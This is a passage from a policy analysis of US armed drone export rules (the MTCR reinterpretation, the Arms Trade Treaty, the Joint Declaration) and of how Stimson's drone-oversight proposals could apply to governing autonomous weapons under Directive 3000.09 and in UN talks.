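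The third change concerned the MTCR itself. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reported that on July 24, 2020, after years of lobbying by weapons manufacturers, the administration announced that it would reinterpret the regime's rules on its own. It had failed to persuade the other members to change them. The United States would now treat Category I drones that flew slower than 800 km per hour as if they were in Category II. The Reaper flies at little more than half that speed. The administration used speed to exempt slow drones, whereas the task force had proposed using it as a reason to examine fast drones more closely while keeping the presumption of denial.

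The Biden administration changed the MTCR policy again, and the second Trump administration went further. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The government can still refuse a sale, but the National Law Review described the change as a departure from the strong presumption against transferring large drones that could carry weapons.

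According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the new policy would help the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries that had struggled to get the best American drones. It also opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which the kingdom had requested that spring. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* noted that Washington had not given or sold large drones to Ukraine because it feared Russia might capture the technology.

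It is too early to say how much the 2025 decision has added to sales. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for the MQ-9B, a newer version of the Reaper, at $12 billion, but some of those deals were signed before the decision. The US Army opened an online drone marketplace in March 2026. By October, the marketplace had processed $800 million in transactions and the Army had extended it to 33 nations, according to *US Army expands drone marketplace to 33 nations* (Bernstein, 2026).

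The Commerce Department, which licenses exports of civil drones, loosened its rules twice in 2026. In January, in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, its Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to export commercial drones with less than an hour of flight time to most close trading partners, because foreign companies already sold such drones widely. In August it raised the threshold for certain national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) explains that the bureau kept restrictions on military users.

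These rules do not cover armed drones, but the line between civil and military models has become hard to draw. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) points out that even hobbyists can now get technology once limited to specialized manufacturers. The same article shows that the government was protecting domestic industry while promoting exports. In the week of the August rule, the White House imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones.

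### The Arms Trade Treaty

US policy binds only US exporters, but the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013, sets legal standards for every country that joins it. The treaty covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms. It does not mention drones, but *The Arms Trade Treaty and Drones* (Stohl and Dick, August 2018) argues that it covers armed drones.

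Their argument relies on Article 5.3, under which members may not define most of these weapons more narrowly than the UN Register of Conventional Arms did when the treaty took effect in December 2014. Governments report their arms transfers to the Register, and its description of combat aircraft did not mention drones at that time either. But a UN expert group had concluded in 2006 that the description covered unmanned versions of combat aircraft, and another group noted in 2013 that the categories for combat aircraft and attack helicopters covered unmanned aerial vehicles. The Register mentioned drones explicitly only after a third group recommended it in 2016.

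The 2006 opinion is weaker support than it appears, because it excluded "specially designed UAVs", a phrase that could describe the Predator and the Reaper. The 2013 opinion and what governments have reported are better evidence. Britain reported importing two armed drones to the Register in 2007, and the United States reported exporting a Reaper to France in 2017. Italy, Belgium and Slovakia have listed unmanned aircraft in their reports under the treaty. Stohl and Dick acknowledged that states still disagreed about what they had to report, especially for drones that a buyer could arm later.

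If the treaty covers armed drones, a member may not export them when it knows the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Without that knowledge, it must still assess the risk that they will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. Stohl and Dick thought governments should consider applying or amending existing rules before writing new ones just for drones. They also asked whether drones were exceptional, or whether the real worry was how states used them and how little they disclosed.

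The treaty's biggest weakness is its membership. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Iran and Turkey are not parties either.

### The Joint Declaration

In October 2016 the Obama administration tried to extend its export principles to other countries through a voluntary declaration, a format that Washington later used again for military AI. By 2018, 53 states had joined the Joint Declaration on armed drones. It has five principles:

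1. International law applies to the use of armed drones.
2. States should export them responsibly, in line with existing arms control norms.
3. Exports should follow the principles of existing control regimes and take into account whether the buyer has kept its international commitments.
4. States should be open about their exports, through voluntary measures.
5. States should keep discussing how to transfer and use these weapons responsibly.

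The declaration did not prohibit any buyer or use, and it set up no body to judge whether an export was responsible, so a government could sign it without changing anything it did. China did not join, and neither did Israel, which CNAS described in 2017 as the top exporter of military drones.

Stohl warned that the declaration risked being a blank check. She and Dick argued that its qualifying phrases made it vaguer than the Arms Trade Treaty, so it could weaken existing rules. An exporter could cite the declaration and claim to have met the international standard. They wrote that the treaty, which is binding, should take precedence for its members. But that does not help with exporters outside the treaty, which most needed a new standard.

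The declaration was meant to be a first step. The United States led a small group of states in drafting more detailed standards, which would have been politically but not legally binding. In June 2018 the Stimson Center reported that the group was still meeting. Two months later Stohl and Dick wrote that the effort had stalled under Trump, and no finished standards have appeared since. In 2026 SIPRI found that there was still no binding instrument specifically for armed drones and that states had struggled to reach consensus in recent multilateral talks, especially because of the war in Ukraine.

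### The case for selling more

The 2017 CNAS report argued for looser export rules. When the United States refuses to sell a drone, the buyer can usually get one elsewhere, so the United States loses a relationship and does little to stop the spread. A partner that buys Chinese drones is harder to operate alongside, and Washington loses its say over how they are used. An American sale can come with conditions and training in how to avoid killing civilians. Sales also pay for research that keeps American companies ahead. CNAS proposed selling only to close partners that accepted the principles of proper use, and it thought drones should face roughly the same rules as other aircraft.

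Stohl and Dick were more concerned with what buyers do once they have drones. They thought drones could make any government more willing to use force, as the task force believed had happened in Washington. If they are right, it matters less who makes the sale, since an American drone would have the same effect on its buyer as a Chinese one. The MTCR also depends on its members reading its rules in roughly the same way. Now that the United States has changed its reading alone, Russia, another member, can cite the American example if it wants to sell something the rules discourage.

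Recent export figures help test these arguments. *SIPRI* (Dimitratos, 2026), a Greek news report on the institute's data, gives the number of military drones that countries exported between 2022 and 2025. The figures include one-way attack drones, loitering munitions (which circle an area before diving on a target) and other drones weighing at least 150 kg. They exclude commercial models and the small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine. The shares below are based on a world total of 16,822.

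| Exporter | Drones, 2022–25 | Share | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,592 | 45% | 95% to Ukraine |
| Iran | 6,800 | 40% | 99% to Russia |
| Germany | 1,000 | 6% | – |
| Poland | 690 | 4% | – |
| Turkey | 381 | 2% | 28 countries |

(The article gives 16,822 as the combined total for the United States and Iran, but their exports add up to 14,392. That is 86 percent of 16,822, the share the article reports for the two countries, so the larger number must be the world total.)

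Most of this trade was wartime supply to Russia or Ukraine. No American export policy would have stopped Iran from arming Russia, and the United States did not need to loosen its rules on Reapers to send Ukraine thousands of smaller drones. The trade also depended heavily on politics. In 2025 American deliveries fell to 402, while Iran exported 2,002.

Outside Ukraine, the United States exported only about 380 drones in four years, almost the same number as Turkey. That supports the claim that other suppliers are filling a gap. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) cites a ranking based on CNAS data that even puts Turkey first, followed by China, the United States, Iran and Israel. This ranking probably differs from SIPRI's because one-way and loitering drones, which made up 97 percent of SIPRI's total, dominate a simple count. China is not in SIPRI's top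 five, although it was the main rival in CNAS's 2017 argument.

But the MTCR explains only part of Turkey's success. Turkey's best seller, the Bayraktar TB2, made up 58 percent of its orders and carries about 150 kg, less than a third of the Category I payload threshold. The presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of that size. Turkey won those customers with a much cheaper aircraft and fewer political conditions. The 2025 decision to reinterpret the MTCR does not make American drones cheaper or reduce the political conditions on their sale. It will help most where a buyer specifically wants a Reaper, as Saudi Arabia does.

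The claim that sales bring influence is harder to test, and the Saudi case is not encouraging. Saudi Arabia flew American fighter jets throughout its air war in Yemen, with American training and maintenance, and its coalition still bombed markets and a crowded funeral hall. Washington had some leverage but was reluctant to use it against a valuable customer. The same could easily happen with drone sales.

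The figures also offer little support to advocates of restraint. American reluctance did not keep armed drones scarce, and SIPRI reports that states are now producing and exporting them at much higher rates. Restraint can still keep the United States from supplying buyers that are likely to misuse them. That goal is narrower than stopping proliferation, and it depends more on assessing the buyer, as the Arms Trade Treaty requires, than on the aircraft's specifications.

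The technology has also moved away from the drones that Washington has debated for ten years. SIPRI notes that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. The Shahed-136, which made up most of Iran's exports to Russia, flies well over 1,000 km but stays out of Category I because it carries only around 50 kg. The United States decided to treat its largest drones as aircraft at a time when the most heavily traded drones were becoming more like missiles. The task force was right that payload and range were too crude a test, but its list of dangerous features omitted low price, which has mattered most in Ukraine because it allows drones to be fired by the thousand.

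## How far is this work a precedent for governing autonomous weapons?

Militaries that fire drones by the thousand are interested in autonomous weapons partly because they cannot easily provide a trained crew for each drone. The Pentagon's definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Stimson's 2014 and 2018 drone reports mostly left these weapons aside, so their value as a precedent depends on how well arguments about remotely piloted aircraft apply to autonomous ones.

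### What Stimson said about autonomy

The 2014 task force briefly discussed autonomous weapons and noted that a few already existed. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and Israel and China had the Harpy, a drone that hunts air-defense systems.

The panel understood why militaries would want more autonomous drones. An enemy can jam the radio link that a remote crew depends on, but an autonomous drone could continue its mission without that link. But the panel feared that autonomy would speed up fighting, which would leave people less time to decide and lead to more mistakes. It wanted the United States to discuss these weapons before anyone used them.

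In Recommendation 6, the task force asked several agencies to review jointly where armed drone technology was heading. The agencies were to identify the legal, ethical and strategic implications, including those of autonomous weapons, and then write a single strategy for research, development and use. Two years later, Stimson could find no public sign of such a review.

In its 2018 plan, the Stimson Center mentioned the worry that drones might kill without "meaningful" human control but made no recommendations about it. The omission is a little surprising, because the study group included Missy Cummings, who had also served on the 2014 panel, and Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

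### What the Pentagon's policy requires

The 2014 Stimson Center report says that Pentagon policy allowed no drone to launch a weapon without human approval. It cites Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The claim was a fair description of practice in 2014, when crews fired the missiles on American drones, but the directive contains no such rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it treats different weapons differently:

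- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, needed just the normal approvals. If a drone carrying one lost contact with its operator, the weapon could not choose a new target.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision could defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They could not select people as targets.
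- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.
- Any other use needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding.

A drone that chose its own human targets was therefore permissible if three senior officials agreed. The task force partly corrected itself in its next sentence, which says that high-ranking officials might approve such weapons in the future. But they would approve a type of weapon and its intended use, and once it was in service, nobody would have to approve each launch.

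The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version and kept the phrase about human judgment. It added that a weapon must stay within the area its commander intended, and that "relevant personnel" must be able to audit and explain its technology. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new senior review. The new version also exempts from senior review some supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones, if they attack only equipment.

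Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision made the procedure clearer without adding major limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association suspected that it was meant to give project managers "a green light". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) said the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The most important is the word "appropriate", since an official could consider it appropriate for a person to choose each target, or only the area and hours in which a weapon may search for targets.

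On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a 90-day deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that haste could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if the new rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest revision of the definitions.

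Meanwhile the Pentagon was preparing to use more of these weapons. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for a new command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

Obama's limits on drone strikes rested on his own authority, and his successor soon loosened them, but the casualty report that Congress had written into law survived. Directive 3000.09 is also executive policy, so a later administration could loosen it too. Both versions of the directive allow the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need; the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains the waiver in the current version.

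Congress has started to put some of this into law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarizes an enacted provision on notification of such waivers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defense bill that would go further, codifying the human-judgment standard and some testing rules and requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill does not define human judgment either, so a future administration could comply while reading the phrase very loosely.

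### Would autonomy enable more attacks?

The task force argued mainly that using drones made officials more willing to attack because it put no pilot at risk. The task force did not apply this argument to autonomy, but its evidence suggests a way to do so.

In 2014 drones still needed crews. The Air Force estimated that it would need 56 percent fewer pilots if each one controlled several aircraft, and autonomy could reduce the number further. An aircraft that works without a radio link could also attack in some well-defended places where a remotely piloted one could not. Autonomy would thus loosen two practical limits on the use of force, much as drones had loosened the limit set by the risk to pilots' lives.

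The effect would probably be smaller for the strikes the task force studied. Killing a particular suspect requires knowing who he is and where he will be, and the panel noted that most countries with armed drones would lack the intelligence network needed to find this out. Autonomy does little to provide such a network. Officials would gain more from autonomy in attacks on types of objects, such as radars or military trucks, which a machine can recognize without identifying a person.

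Autonomous weapons also carry a different danger of escalation. The panel feared that low-cost strikes would tempt presidents into one small war after another, over years. If both sides had autonomous weapons, the machines might respond to each other's attacks before any leader had decided to fight. Scharre has called this a "flash war", after the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs can cause. Publishing casualty figures a year later might discourage presidents from starting more small wars, but it would do nothing to prevent a flash war.

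### One strike, reviewed twice

The 2014 panel wanted an independent commission to examine past strikes. A hypothetical case shows how much of that review would still work for autonomous weapons. Suppose an American missile hits a pickup truck in Yemen and kills four farm workers whom nobody meant to attack.

In one version, a crew flies a Reaper by remote control. Analysts have watched the truck for two days and believe it belongs to an al-Qaida commander. An officer approves the attack and the crew fires. In the other version, an officer sends an autonomous drone to patrol an area 20 km square for six hours and attack any truck with a mounted machine gun. Senior officials have approved the drone for this use, but its software mistakes a load of irrigation pipe for a gun.

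| Question | Remotely piloted | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Who died? | Video, witnesses, local reports | The same, though there may be less video |
| Was the attack lawful? | Examine the decision to hit this truck | Examine the choice of area, target type and weapon |
| Why this truck? | Question the analysts and the crew | Examine sensor data, software and test results |
| Who was at fault? | Probably an analyst or the officer | Perhaps the officer, the testers or the supplier |
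| Did it help US security? | Compare the gain with the local reaction | The same |
| How can officials prevent a repeat? | Change the rules or the training | Fix the software, narrow the mission or withdraw the weapon |

The commission could do about half its work in the same way. It could count the dead, recommend payments to their families and judge whether the attack was worth making. The legal question changes more, because in the second version no officer ever considered this truck. The commissioners would have to ask whether it was reasonable to release that weapon in a farming area at all, rather than whether the officer had good reason to think that the truck was a lawful target.

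The hardest part is finding out why the weapon selected the truck. The panel's plan gave the commissioners access to government documents and officials but did not mention contractors, who might hold the training data and the records of earlier faults, and employ the only engineers able to explain them. The 2023 directive's requirement that the technology be auditable by "relevant personnel" would help, but those personnel need not include an outside commission.

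Suppliers can also influence how the military uses their products, which the maker of a Predator generally could not. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions. A commission that looked only at the chain of command would miss a dispute like this, even if the dispute had determined what the weapon could do.

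Responsibility for even an ordinary drone strike is complicated, though, because analysts, lawyers, commanders and crews all contribute to the strike. It was further complicated, according to the 2018 Stimson Center plan, because the United States was giving foreign forces live intelligence from its drones, which they used for their own attacks. Stimson wanted credible assurances from those partners before Washington shared such intelligence, and regular checks that they were keeping their word. A similar rule could require a software supplier to promise, before the military bought its product, to preserve its records and open them to investigators.

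Autonomy has one advantage for a reviewer, which is that software can be rerun in a way that a tired analyst's decision cannot. If the drone stored its sensor data, investigators could run the same data through the same software to see whether it repeated the mistake. They could then change one detail at a time until the mistake no longer occurred. But this method fails if the drone kept no record, or if it was a one-way weapon that destroyed the record when it hit its target.

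The number of attacks would cause another problem. Reviewing a selection of strikes made sense when there had been only about 400. But if autonomous weapons made 2,000 attacks and chose the wrong target in 10 of them, commissioners who examined 20 attacks at random would have about a 90 percent chance of missing all 10 mistakes. Complaints from families would lead them to some of the mistakes, but they would learn more by testing each version of the software, because a fault in one copy is usually in all of them.

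Public disclosure needs to change less than the commission does to cover autonomous weapons. The government can publish the place, date and death toll of an attack whether a person or a machine chose the target. It would also need to say whether the weapon was operating autonomously, since many weapons can work in either mode and video of the explosion doesn't show which was used.

### Software is harder to control at the border

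The task force had already recognized that limits on payload and range do not cover swarms of small drones. Autonomy weakens those limits further, because it adds almost nothing to an aircraft's weight and need not change its range. A company could deliver a remotely piloted drone under an ordinary license and, a year later, send the software that makes it autonomous. Officials would find that software harder to track than aircraft, which they can count, because a buyer can copy it without limit.

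Tan points out that some American weapons can act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them. That restriction does not bind a foreign army. The 2023 directive sends foreign sales through the Pentagon's existing procedures for protecting technology. Human Rights Watch warned that the United States would lose exclusive control of any weapons it exported. A seller could ask for the same promises of proper use that Washington asks of drone buyers, but an inspector could not tell from counting the aircraft in a hangar whether the buyer had changed the software.

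The Arms Trade Treaty's requirement to assess the buyer applies better to autonomous weapons. A government that bombs markets with piloted jets is also an unsuitable buyer of autonomous drones, and an exporter can know that without examining any code.

### A declaration or a treaty

The United States has approached military AI much as it approached drone exports. In February 2023 it announced a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states, though not China or Russia, later endorsed it, about as many as had joined the Joint Declaration on armed drones. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so Washington was largely asking other states to adopt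 its own policy.

The follow-up to the 2023 declaration was more open than the work on the unfinished drone standards. Six governments (the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands) had worked on those standards in private, with Israel and Turkey as observers. The 2018 Stimson Center plan reported fears that this work would provide only a "veneer of oversight". States that endorsed the 2023 declaration held a full meeting in March 2024 and set up working groups. But this effort also depends on an American government that wants to lead it. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, the United States declined to join a separate statement that 35 countries supported.

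The UN talks are older and could produce binding rules. They began in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a month before the task force published its report. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

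The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a result. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, states voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. The United States voted against a similar resolution the following year.

Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a binding ban since 2012. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. Supporters of a treaty think that machines cannot make the judgments the law of war requires, and that national policies are too easy to change. The rewriting of Directive 3000.09 on a 90-day deadline is good evidence for their view of national policies.

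The United States has generally held that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that each state should review its own. The task force took a similar view of drones, but it also argued that a legal strike can still fall short of the rule of law. Attacks by autonomous weapons could fall short in the same way if governments kept the software and test results secret. A treaty would not automatically change that, since a state could sign a ban and still keep its code secret.

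Three people who worked on the Stimson reports have since taken positions on autonomous weapons. One of them, Rosa Brooks, who co-chaired the task force, published "In Defense of Killer Robots" in *Foreign Policy* in 2015. She argued that frightened or angry soldiers often break the law of war and that machines might come to obey it better. Her argument resembles the panel's claim that drones kill fewer civilians than other weapons, and shares the weakness of comparing what a technology could do with how people have actually behaved.

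Cummings argued in 2019 that governments should focus less on "meaningful human control" and more on "meaningful human certification", in which experts establish before a weapon enters service that it performs well enough. People supervising fast systems react slowly and make mistakes, so a human in the loop may add little. Her proposal resembles the directive's senior review, but it depends on tests that reproduce what an enemy will do, and enemies try to act in ways the tests didn't anticipate.

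In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre doubted that a ban on all autonomous weapons would last, because they are too useful against ships, aircraft and missiles. He thought a ban on only those that target people had a better chance, since militaries need them less. Such a ban would cover a drone that hunts for individual fighters, but probably not one that hunts for trucks with machine guns, even though the trucks have people in them.
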